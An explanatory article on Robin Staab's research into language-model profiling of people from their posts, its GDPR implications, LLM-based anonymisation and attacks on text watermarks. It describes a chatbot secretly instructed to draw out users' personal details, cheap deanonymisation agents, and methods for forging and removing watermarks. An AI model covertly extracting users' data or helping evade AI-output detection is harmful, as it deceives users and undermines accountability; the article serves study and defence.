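# Robin Staab's research on AI profiling and text watermarks: what it implies for privacy law and marking rules

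## Who is Robin Staab, and how cheaply can language models profile people?

Robin Staab is a computer scientist who joined the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab) at ETH Zurich in Switzerland as a doctoral student in July 2023. In papers written there with colleagues, Staab studies what language models can find out about people and whether a hidden mark can show that a model wrote a text. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions and follow written instructions. Attribute inference means working out a personal detail, such as where someone lives, from text that does not state it. It is relevant to data protection law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with a secret key can detect. Such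 watermarks bear on legal duties to mark AI output, such as the one in Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

Staab's profile on the lab's website, which covers the period up to 2024, lists Martin Vechev as doctoral adviser. It also lists two earlier degrees from ETH Zurich, a 2021 internship at the software company Snyk and the 2023 Willi Studer Prize for the best master's degree in computer science. Vechev's group, SRI Lab, also works well beyond privacy. It lists among its products Silq, a programming language for quantum computers, and LatticeFlow, a company that helps firms deploy trustworthy AI.

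The author database entry *Robin Staab* lists at least 28 papers between 2021 and October 2025. Besides the 2023 study of attribute inference, the privacy papers include one on inferring details from photographs, one on using language models to anonymise text, and two on data minimisation, the practice of collecting no more data than a task needs. The first watermark paper is *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), whose first author is Nikola Jovanović. Later ones cover how to detect a watermark from outside the model, how to spot a forged one, and how to watermark models that anyone can download. Staab also co-wrote COMPL-AI (2024), a set of technical tests based on the EU AI Act. Several 2025 papers concern attacks on models, such as backdoors that activate only when someone trains the model further.

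### Inferring a detail is different from remembering it

In 2023 most privacy research on language models dealt with memorisation, where a model repeats pieces of its training data. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues illustrate this in *SynthPAI* with a Mr Bud, whose address appears in the training data. When someone types the beginning of the sentence that contains it, the model completes the sentence with the address. This is a real danger, but it is limited to information in the training data.

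In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) studied what a model could infer about the author of a text it had never seen. In their opening example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at a nasty intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, because drivers there in particular use that manoeuvre (a right turn from the left-hand lane). The comment names no city, and the model needed no stored facts about the writer, only general knowledge of traffic rules that no developer would think of deleting from the training data. The comment is synthetic, like all the posts the researchers printed, but these stay close to their real material.

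To test whether the models had read the Reddit posts in training and remembered who wrote them, Staab and colleagues gave models the beginnings of 720 longer comments from their dataset and compared each continuation with the original. They checked the close matches by hand and found two well-known jokes, thirteen web links, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme. This is good evidence against word-for-word recall, although the team could not run the check on Anthropic's Claude models.

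### The Reddit experiment

The main experiment used 520 randomly sampled public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Staab and colleagues read the profiles themselves, partly to keep the data away from contract workers, and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They rated how certain they were of each inference and how hard it was to make, both on a scale of one to five. They could see which Reddit forum each comment came from and, for the hardest cases, use a search engine. The nine models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had only the comments and their dates. Each model gave three ranked guesses per attribute.

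GPT-4 was the most accurate model. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses did 95.2% of the time. Accuracy rose with size in Meta's Llama 2 models, from 51% for the smallest to 66% for the largest. Neither commercial anonymisation software nor the models' own refusals did much to prevent the inferences.

The results of Staab and colleagues vary a good deal by attribute:

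| Attribute | Labels scored | GPT-4 right on first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Sex makes up more than a quarter of the labels and has only two possible answers. Without it, the average drops to about 81%. Location is a more impressive result than income, because the model had to name a place without a list of options, whereas it chose income from five brackets. An age counted as correct if it fell within five years of the label.

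The 85.5% figure shows how often GPT-4 agrees with a human reader who is fairly sure of the answer. GPT-4 could surely find out less about a Reddit user picked at random. The researchers drew comments only from 381 forums that they thought likely to reveal personal attributes, many of them about a particular city, state or country. They also scored only the labels they had been at least "quite certain" of, which removed 118 of 1,184. That left 1,066 labels across 520 people, or about two per person out of a possible eight. For the remaining details, careful readers with a search engine had found nothing they were fairly sure of.

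The labels are also unverified, because nobody asked the Reddit users whether they really lived in Houston or earned under $30,000. As a check, the team relabeled about a quarter of the dataset, and the two readers agreed on 222 of 246 labels, with only seven serious conflicts. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222, so some of its apparent errors probably come from doubtful labels. But two people can make the same mistake, and a model that has learned from human writing may well share their stereotypes. The team did not publish the profiles because they are sensitive, so outsiders cannot recheck the labels. *SPARC* (2026), which deals with profiling people from transcribed speech, calls building datasets a central challenge in the field for this reason.

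Tests on other data make the result more believable. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the gender of people whose tweets were used in a 2018 academic competition, then checked its guesses against labels supplied by the organisers. It got about 90% right. The best competition entry, a system built for the task, got 82%, though the two test samples were not identical. In 2024 the Zurich group released SynthPAI, a substitute for the Reddit data with more than 7,800 machine-written comments attributed to 300 invented people. GPT-4 was about 78% accurate on it.

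The more useful check comes from outside the group, in *GraphProfiler* by Khan, He and colleagues (2026), which reran the direct method from the 2023 paper with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The method scored 88.7% on SynthPAI and 92.1% on 208 real Reddit users who had declared their age or sex in the tag beside their username. For the Reddit test, the researchers first removed comments that gave the answer away. Because the users supplied these labels themselves, there is much less worry about human guesswork, though only for age and sex. The scoring was somewhat generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

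Khan and colleagues also traced which posts their profiling system had relied on. For the typical user, these were about 3% of the posting history. Those posts alone allowed a correct inference 52% of the time, against 7.5% for the same number of random posts. The inferences rest mostly on passing remarks, such as a mention of a hook turn or a school deadline, and the writer has little chance of knowing which remarks gave the information away.

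### A chatbot that steers the conversation

Staab and colleagues also considered a chatbot that actively draws out personal information, rather than just reading old posts. It seems to the user like a friendly conversation partner, but its operator has secretly instructed it to keep a running summary of the user's location, age and sex, and to choose each remark to fill the gaps.

Testing this on real people would have been hard to justify, so GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users. The simulated users had invented biographies and instructions not to reveal the private details. Over 224 conversations with 20 such users, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex). These figures are a good deal lower than the Reddit results, though the researchers call them similar, and guessing sex at random would be right 50% of the time.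 The simulation shows that a chatbot can pursue a hidden aim of this kind with some success, but it cannot show how real people would respond or whether they would notice.

### What a profile cost in 2023

People could always do this kind of detective work, so the low cost reported in the 2023 study matters as much as the model's accuracy. Two researchers labelled the Reddit profiles over seven days, each working about eight hours a day, for a total of 112 hours. At $20 an hour, Staab and colleagues estimated the cost at roughly $2,250. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in about 27.5 minutes for about $20, with eight requests running in parallel. The model was therefore around 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper.

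That is roughly 4 cents per profile for the model and $4.30 for human readers. For a million profiles of the same length, the model would cost about $38,000 and, at the same speed, take a little over five weeks. Human readers would cost $4.3 million and need about 215,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. A security service might pay that much. A stalker or a small advertising firm would not, but could perhaps find $38,000, and would more likely want only a few hundred profiles, at about $4 per hundred.

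Several corrections apply to this comparison, but none comes near to closing the hundredfold gap. The prices are from 2023, and Staab and colleagues already noted a threefold price cut for newer versions of GPT-4. The human cost is probably too high as well, because the labellers were building a research dataset, with certainty and difficulty scores for each entry, and a snoop would work less carefully. The $20 figure, however, leaves out the cost of collecting the posts and doesn't account for errors. At two details per person and 85.5% accuracy, a million profiles would contain about 300,000 wrong details, with nothing to show the buyer which ones they are.

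### What newer systems can do

GPT-4 worked only from the text it was given. Newer systems are agents, meaning the model can search the web, open pages and choose what to look for next. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with a person's full name and affiliation and assembles a profile from public sources. They report over 90% factual accuracy in under 10 minutes for less than $3.

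The main test covered 30 computer scientists who had consented. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person in about 21 minutes, and 93% of them were correct. The $3 ceiling applies to this model. With GPT-4o, the agent found 70 facts in about five minutes with 92% accuracy, but the model refused to proceed in 30% of cases. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct. GPT-4o with ordinary web search and a reasoning step was as accurate as the full agent but found only nine facts, so the agent's advantage over it is breadth.

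In a follow-up, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked their own profiles and confirmed 92% of the facts. Their checks are more reliable than an outside reader's labels. The agent, now running on GPT-4.1, took six minutes on average. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work in one city, from another city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. The agent inferred the person's commuting routine and the location of the family home, and estimated their wealth. The volunteer confirmed all three.

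The $3 and 4-cent figures don't show that profiling has become more expensive, because they come from different tasks. In the 2023 experiment, models inferred a handful of attributes from anonymous text. Chen and colleagues started with a known person, and many of the facts they gathered were career steps and achievements that someone had already published. Academics also leave a much larger public trail than most people, and Chen and colleagues describe their results as a possible upper bound.

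Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), from ETH Zurich, the research programme MATS and Anthropic, studied a separate task called re-identification, which means linking anonymous text to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, they took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web search to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%), got 25 wrong and declined to guess the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a second experiment, they matched LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When tuned so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45% of the people, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

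Lermen and colleagues say that people who openly link their real name to an account are easier to find than most pseudonymous users. They expect the share of people found to be lower in real use, but see no reason for the share of wrong answers to rise. The amount of text also matters. When they tried to match people across film forums on Reddit, holding precision at 90%, they found 3% of those who had discussed one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

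Lermen and colleagues, who thank Staab for feedback, adopt the 2023 paper's central point that the models pick up the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at a lower cost. They also cite a study of court decisions in which language models re-identified people well from Wikipedia text but struggled with the anonymised rulings.

Language models can also profile people from the data on their phones. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Mickens, 2026) reports a study in which 465 people ran a language-model profiling system on their own phones, where an app may have access to photos, messages and calendars. The system drew intrusive conclusions from only part of that data, and seeing them changed how willing participants were to grant apps access in future.

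## What does cheap profiling mean for enforcing data protection law?

The only direct legal claim Staab and colleagues make in the 2023 study is that all the attributes they tested count as personal data under the GDPR, because someone could combine them with other information to identify a person. That claim does not settle who would be liable for a profile or how an authority would discover one, which are matters of legal argument. The argument below is based on the findings, the text of the GDPR and rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, and names commentators where a point is theirs.

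### When is the writer of a text identifiable?

Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time needed and the available technology. Because cost is one of these factors, the law covers more text as identification gets cheaper. When the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, linking a pseudonymous forum account to a name took a patient investigator. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested on Hacker News users usually did it for a few dollars.

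Attribute inference alone may not reveal who a person is. Staab and colleagues point out that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, single out half of the US population. But their Reddit experiment covered only about two attributes per person, and ages were approximate. A man of about 40 in Melbourne is still one of a few hundred thousand people. To name him, a profiler needs more clues or an agent that can search for them.

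The Court of Justice considered identifiability in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the auditor Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information linking them to the people who wrote them. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, that the SRB had not told them about the transfer.

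The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so an authority need not analyse the opinion's content, purpose or effects. Many forum posts would count as personal opinions. The Court also held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, since a recipient may be unable to identify anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on what the SRB itself could do when it collected the comments, regardless of what Deloitte could do later. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the regulation's definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's, so the reasoning carries over.

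A company could use this ruling to argue that scraped posts without usernames are not personal data in its hands. Cheap inference weakens that argument, because anyone can now rent the means to identify the writers. But Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* links the dispute to the Court's earlier *Breyer* ruling, under which identifiability depends on context and on realistic, lawful means. The company may therefore say that inference does not count if using it to identify the writers would be illegal. It would be odd if text lost protection because misusing it is illegal. Neither case required the Court to apply the test to a language model.

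The European Commission proposed a relative test, under which the same information could be personal data for one organisation and not for another. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, would have added three sentences to the legal definition, according to Millendorf in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states kept the existing definition in the position they agreed in October 2026, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so final negotiations could not begin.

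The current definition therefore remains in force. The dispute over wording probably matters less for cheap profiling than it seems, because under either version an organisation with access to a capable language model would struggle to show that it cannot identify people.

### Does the law protect inferred details?

The GDPR protects information about a person however someone obtained it, and its definition of profiling includes predicting a person's health, economic situation or location. A guess about an identifiable person's income is personal data, just as their payslip is, even if the guess is wrong. People have a right to demand a correction, but they can use it only if they know the guess exists.

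Article 9 forbids processing sensitive data, including data on health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. None of the eight attributes in the 2023 study is on the list, but some can indirectly reveal data that is. In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the Court considered a Lithuanian law under which an authority published declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. It held that publishing the name counts as processing sensitive data because the name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. A profile that gives a writer's sex and mentions a husband or wife reveals the same information.

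Article 9 may cover a model's answer even though the answer is only probable. In case C-21/23, a 2024 ruling about an online pharmacy, the Court treated orders for medicines as health data even though a customer might have ordered them for someone else. Similarly, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, endorsed guidelines in 2018 warning that profiling can create sensitive data from ordinary data, for example by inferring someone's health from their food shopping.

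A profiler would probably invoke the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. But someone who mentions a clinic or a prayer time in passing has hardly made public the health condition or religion that a profiler infers from the remark.

The drawback of the broad reading is that if Article 9 covers every text from which a model could infer religion or health, it covers almost any large collection of ordinary writing, including newspaper archives. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains more broadly that authorities have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". A narrower reading would apply Article 9 only when someone draws the sensitive inference or sets out to do so. That would cover profilers and exempt archives, but it is hard to reconcile with the Lithuanian case, where it was enough that readers could draw the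 inference.

### Who is responsible for a profile?

The main duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. Someone who repeats the Reddit experiment for gain, collecting the posts and writing the prompt, is the controller. A model provider that only follows a business customer's instructions is normally a processor, with narrower duties such as keeping the data secure. It becomes a controller when it processes data for its own purposes, for instance by profiling its chatbot's users. The forum is a controller for the posts it hosts, but that doesn't make it responsible for what a stranger later does with a copy.

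The chatbot that secretly draws out a user's age, sex and location is an easier case for enforcement. Its operator chose the purpose and hid it, which breaches the duty to tell people why their data is being collected.

The GDPR exempts individuals engaged in a purely personal or household activity, but the Court reads the exemption narrowly. It denied the exemption in 2003 to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. Someone who profiles a former partner and posts the result online is therefore a controller. If they keep the profile to themselves, they may well be exempt, and the victim would have to rely on criminal law against stalking or harassment. This gap is more of a problem now that private individuals can afford profiling.

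Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for such private processing. This might cover a company that runs the model as an online service, but it is little help when the stalker runs a downloaded model at home.

### How would a regulator find out?

A company that profiles people from public posts must normally inform them within a month. It must also give people the information it holds about them if they ask, which under the 2018 guidelines includes the profile as well as the data behind it. But people won't be informed if the company ignores the first rule, and they can use the second only if they know which company to ask.

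Access requests work when people know who is processing their data. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. But when a stranger copies a Reddit user's posts, the user doesn't know where to send a request.

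A Norwegian case against Xandr, a Microsoft advertising subsidiary, shows what enforcement can look like, though it did not concern language models. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, Norway's data protection authority issued its decision on 2 October 2026 under Article 6, on lawful processing, and Article 9. The data came from the dating app Grindr, whose users are mostly gay or bisexual men, so being on the app is evidence of a person's sexual orientation.

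The authority did not uncover the processing by itself. Kaldestad (2026), in *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros*, credits the Norwegian Consumer Council, and the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint in 2020, six years before the fine. Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, reports that Xandr deleted Grindr records during the investigation. Rijo also reports that the decision set the fine at €8.5 million, slightly below the press release figure, and that the legal maximum was €20 million. Xandr had three weeks to appeal.

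Profiling people from public text is harder for outsiders to detect than an app that sends data to advertisers. The app produces network traffic that they can record, whereas the profiler never touches anyone's phone or accounts. The evidence would be in the model provider's logs, the forum's records of mass downloading or the profiler's own files. Authorities can demand such records from a company, but they first need a reason to suspect it. A complaint would probably begin with a leak, a whistleblower or a scam message containing suspiciously detailed personal information. Firms that sell profiles are easier to find, because they have to advertise. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 report that companies were already using language models to categorise people by their posts.

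The EDPB's main opinion on AI models, from December 2024, is of limited help here because it deals largely with training data and whether a model can reveal it. Researchers have had a similar focus. Help Net Security's *Most AI privacy research looks the wrong way* describes a review of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, of which 92% dealt with leaks of training data or direct exposure of chats. The remaining 8% covered inference and several other risks.

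### Anonymisation tools and refusals

If enforcement comes late or never, people need other protection. Staab and colleagues tested a commercial Microsoft tool that replaces names, places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, even though the tool was supposed to have removed every mention of a place. The results across the five attributes that the tool supports depend on how hard the labellers had found each inference:

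| Difficulty for human readers | GPT-4 on original text | GPT-4 after the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The tool works best when the writer states the detail openly. It also helps at level 4, where a reader often has to look up something like a local event, because the tool deletes the event's name. It does much less against slang and indirect clues. The last row is weak evidence because its percentages represent nine and eight correct answers out of 13.

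Model providers could also make their models refuse to profile people. In 2023, Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the profiling requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, so another safety filter may have caused them. In the most comparable newer test, by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o refused 30% of requests. Those requests named their target, which makes the purpose more obvious, so the figures don't show a trend. A profiler whose request is refused can also try another model.

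### Using a language model to anonymise text

In their 2024 paper, Staab and colleagues used the same ability to protect the writer's privacy. One language model tries to infer personal attributes from a text and explains its reasoning. A second model rewrites the passages that revealed those attributes. The first model then tries again on the new version, and the process repeats until that model can infer nothing or a fixed number of rounds is reached.

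The researchers tested this on 426 of the shorter Reddit profiles. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original text, 66.3% after Microsoft's tool and 41.6% after five rounds of the new method. Without the attacker's feedback, the method did about ten percentage points worse. It removed precise locations especially well. After three rounds, GPT-4 identified the city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after Microsoft's tool. GPT-4 still identified the country correctly 46% of the time.

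The anonymised text also stayed readable. Fifty people rated 200 samples, and the new method scored 0.89 for readability on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for Microsoft's tool.

An accuracy of 41.6% is still high for supposedly anonymous text. Some of it comes from guesses that no rewriting can prevent. For example, a model can assume that someone who writes about lipstick is a woman and will usually be right. GPT-4 also served as the attacker during rewriting and then tested the final text, which probably makes the main result look better than it is. Staab and colleagues warn that a more capable attacker, or one with background knowledge, might still succeed, which matters for old posts because they stay online while models improve.

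Profiling is also cheaper than protecting against it. The rewriting cost up to 3.5 cents per comment per round, so five rounds for a Reddit profile with about eleven comments would cost up to $2, roughly fifty times as much as profiling the person. Models that run on the user's own computer narrow this gap because they are cheaper, and they spare the user from sending the original text to a provider. One such model, Llama 3.1 70B, came close to GPT-4's results.

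Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) ran a partial independent test in *Beyond PII*. They gave ChatGPT short texts from the synthetic SynthPAI dataset, told it which attribute to hide and asked for one rewrite. Half of the rewrites blocked the inference. Rescriber, a tool that replaces or generalises personal details, blocked it in 24% or 12% of cases, depending on the setting. The result supports the claim that language models beat conventional tools, but the study did not test the repeated attack and repair that makes the Zurich method work.

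### Can people foresee what a model will infer?

Wang and colleagues ran that study mainly to see how well people understand the risk. In mid-2025, they showed 240 US adults four texts each and asked which of eight attributes a language model could infer from each text. Each text revealed one attribute, which participants spotted 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% of participants got all four texts right.

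Participants then rewrote the texts, knowing which attribute to hide, and succeeded 28% of the time. Most paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. Making the text vaguer worked better. For a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz, ChatGPT wrote "a famous palace", which still revealed the city. One participant wrote "the local ghost story spot" and also removed the mentions of the executed monarch and the ornate halls.

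The participants worked on invented comments by other people and knew the survey was about privacy. They might be more careful with their own secrets, but in ordinary life nobody tells them which attribute to hide. The result weakens any legal claim that people accept profiling by posting in public. A company that relies on its legitimate interests instead of consent has to consider what people reasonably expect, and most of these participants did not expect the inference.

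### Collecting less in the first place

Data minimisation is also a legal duty under the GDPR. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) counts at least 166 EU fines for breaches of it. In one case, a tax agency was fined €2.75 million for collecting applicants' citizenship to detect childcare benefit fraud, although knowing whether they were residents would have worked just as well.

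In their paper, the researchers propose vertical data minimisation, which means collecting less detail about each person, such as an age group instead of an exact age. An organisation first studies a small sample of detailed records to learn which distinctions matter for its task, then asks everyone else only for the broader categories. Their algorithm chooses these categories with a decision tree. At each split, it minimises a weighted sum of how mixed the outcome to be predicted is within each group (weight 1 − α) and how uniform the personal attributes are (weight α). A higher α gives more weight to privacy.

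On US census data, where the task was to predict whether someone had a job, the algorithm reduced 196 possible attribute values to 34 and raised the prediction error by only one percentage point. Ten of the 16 attributes, including race and ancestry, were unnecessary. An attacker who tried to reconstruct the original values from the broad categories was wrong 23% of the time, not much better than the 27.5% error rate from always guessing the most common value.

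Broad categories do not guarantee anonymity. In one test with 223,531 records, 44 people each had a unique combination of categories. *SoK* (2025) reviews later methods that choose which attributes to leave out for each person.

The 2023 method works on tables and cannot be applied directly to forum posts or chats. It also depends on the organisation wanting to comply. A company could use attribute inference to get round the data minimisation principle by leaving income off its form and estimating it from a customer's messages. The estimate would still be personal data that the company had to justify, but an inspector would see a form that collects only what is needed.

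### Should the law regulate inference itself?

Some critics think rules about data cannot deal with this kind of profiling. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm From Inference* argues that recent US federal proposals cover inferred data but still treat identifiable pieces of information as the source of harm. People can ask to see, correct or delete a record, but not a model's ability to infer things about them. The article therefore also calls for rules on this ability, including broader definitions and enforceable impact assessments.

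The argument is stronger in the United States than in the EU, where the GDPR already covers inferences about identifiable people and requires impact assessments for high-risk profiling. A duty on model developers to limit what their models can infer would be new in Europe. Developers probably couldn't meet it without removing the general knowledge that makes a model useful. Removing that knowledge would also make models worse at anonymising text, since Staab and colleagues found that larger models in the same family were better anonymisers.

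Another objection concerns the authorities that would enforce a new rule. Truth on the Market argues that, without reform, the authorities that read the GDPR broadly will read any new exemptions narrowly. That argument is about the Digital Omnibus, but it applies at least as much to a new rule on something as loosely defined as the ability to infer. A ban on selling inferred profiles, or on chatbots with hidden instructions to collect personal details, would be narrower and would give an authority a seller or an operator to investigate. It would do nothing about someone at home who profiles a neighbour.

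## How well do text watermarks withstand forgery and removal?

The text watermark designs that Staab and colleagues attacked in 2024 were vulnerable to both forgery and removal. The watermark Google has since deployed resists forgery fairly well, but ordinary paraphrasing removes it.

### How a detector recognises a watermark

The best-studied design is the green list, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the preceding word or words sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then makes every green word slightly more likely. The lists change from one position to the next, so readers are unlikely to notice anything odd, but someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. (Models actually choose tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

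In a text written without the key, green words appear only by chance. If the green list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of L words should contain about γL green words. The detector calculates how many standard deviations the actual number, n, lies above that:

z = (n − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ))

With a green share of 0.25, a 400-word text contains on average 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 8.66. If it contains 130, its z-score is 30 / 8.66, or about 3.46. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag this text, because its threshold is about 3.09. A 100-word text with the same proportion of green words scores only 1.73 and is not flagged, which is why short texts are hard to check.

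At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a platform that checks a million human texts would make about 1,000 false accusations. The real number may be higher, because the formula treats every word as an independent draw and real texts repeat themselves. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a million unwatermarked web texts. At a nominal rate of 1 in 1,000, two green-list versions, LeftHash and SelfHash, flagged 1,218 and 1,514 texts. At 1 in 100,000, where the formula predicts ten false positives, LeftHash produced ten and SelfHash 136. Providers therefore need to measure the error rate on real text. The paper's own design, which counts each repeated word pair only once, produced fewer false positives than predicted at every setting, and at the strictest one it still detected 99.4% of watermarked texts of 200 tokens.

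Providers can't simply strengthen the watermark, because watermarking sometimes pushes the model away from the right word. In the same study, the LeftHash and SelfHash watermarks cut a small model's score on school maths problems from 81% to about 75%.

### The 2024 attack on green lists

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) tested five green-list designs on open models. Their simulated attacker could query the watermarked model but had neither the key nor access to the detector. The attack needed 30,000 queries, which would have cost about $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. The attack is possible because a consistent secret rule leaves statistical traces in the output.

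The main target was SelfHash, which earlier researchers had thought safe from forgery. Over 80% of the forged texts passed as watermarked at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and were rated good enough in quality by GPT-4. In the main tests of the other four designs, forgery succeeded between 54% and 97% of the time. Forgery worked just as well for harmful requests, including ones the watermarked model always refused.

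The researchers tested removal on texts averaging more than 1,000 tokens, because longer texts give the detector more evidence. An ordinary paraphrasing program almost never removed the SelfHash watermark from these texts, but removal succeeded over 80% of the time when the attacker also used what the queries had revealed about the secret rule. This result showed that one weakness could allow both forgery and removal, whereas specialists had believed that an easily forged watermark would at least be hard to remove.

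The $42 covers only the queries, and it is an estimate because the researchers ran the models themselves. They knew of no text watermark in commercial use at the time. The result shows what was possible against the leading published designs of early 2024, but it is weak evidence about a provider that limits queries or uses a different design.

### Why forgery and removal harm different people

If someone publishes racist propaganda with a forged watermark, the detector attributes it to a company whose model didn't write it. Some watermarks also encode which customer requested the text, so a forger could incriminate a customer who had nothing to do with it. Jovanović and colleagues also added a watermark to existing texts by paraphrasing them, with a success rate of at least 74% in several tests. Someone could do this to a journalist's article and circulate the new version as proof that the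 journalist had used AI. Because forgery is possible, a person who did generate a harmful text can also claim that somebody faked the watermark.

Removing a watermark lets a student or spammer escape detection. This harms the teachers, readers and platforms that rely on the detector, but it does not lead to false accusations. The absence of a watermark therefore proves very little, because the text may come from a person, from a model without a watermark or from someone who paraphrased watermarked text.

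A watermark that is easy to remove but hard to forge is still useful for detecting model answers that people copy without changes, and a positive result is reasonably good evidence that the model wrote the text. If the watermark is also easy to forge, a positive result is weak evidence.

### SynthID-Text is harder to forge but easy to remove

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's design, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in October 2024. SynthID-Text changes only how the model selects each word, not how the model is trained. The software draws several candidates according to the model's own probabilities and uses the secret key to give each one scores. The candidates then compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the winner becomes the next word. A detector with the key can later check whether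 a text contains unusually many high-scoring words.

Google uses SynthID-Text in the Gemini app and website. In December 2024, three members of SRI Lab tested it on a local copy of Meta's Llama 2, so their figures do not come from Gemini itself. Staab was not a co-author of these tests, which Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, compare with the earlier results on green lists:

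| Design | Forgery | Removal by ordinary paraphrasing | Removal after learning about the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic green list | 82% | 26% | 85% |
| SelfHash | 81% | 2% | 90% |
| SynthID-Text | 4% | over 90% | nearly 100% |

Much of the difference comes from how many preceding words SynthID-Text uses to set the scores. When it uses more words, an attacker sees each combination less often and learns less about the rule. But removal also becomes easier, because paraphrasing one word disrupts the check on several words that follow. The tournament and a feature that switches the watermark off when a phrase repeats reduced forgery further, from 15% to 4%.

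The 4% figure probably understates the risk. The team reused its 2024 attack without adapting it to SynthID-Text, and tripling the number of queries raised the forgery rate to 15%. An alternative detector, which learns from the particular model's output, lowered the rate to 5%. Even 15% could be enough for someone who needs only one convincing fake, though a forger without access to the detector wouldn't know which attempt had worked.

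### Forged texts leave clues

A provider may also be able to tell a forged watermark from a real one. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024), which Staab co-wrote, presents a test based on the fact that a forger learns the rule from a limited sample. The forger knows which words are green after common phrases but has to guess after rare ones. Genuine watermarked text does not have this gap, because the key works equally well after any phrase. The test therefore checks whether the green words in a suspicious text depend on how common the surrounding phrases are. It needs the key, so only the provider, or someone it trusts, can run it.

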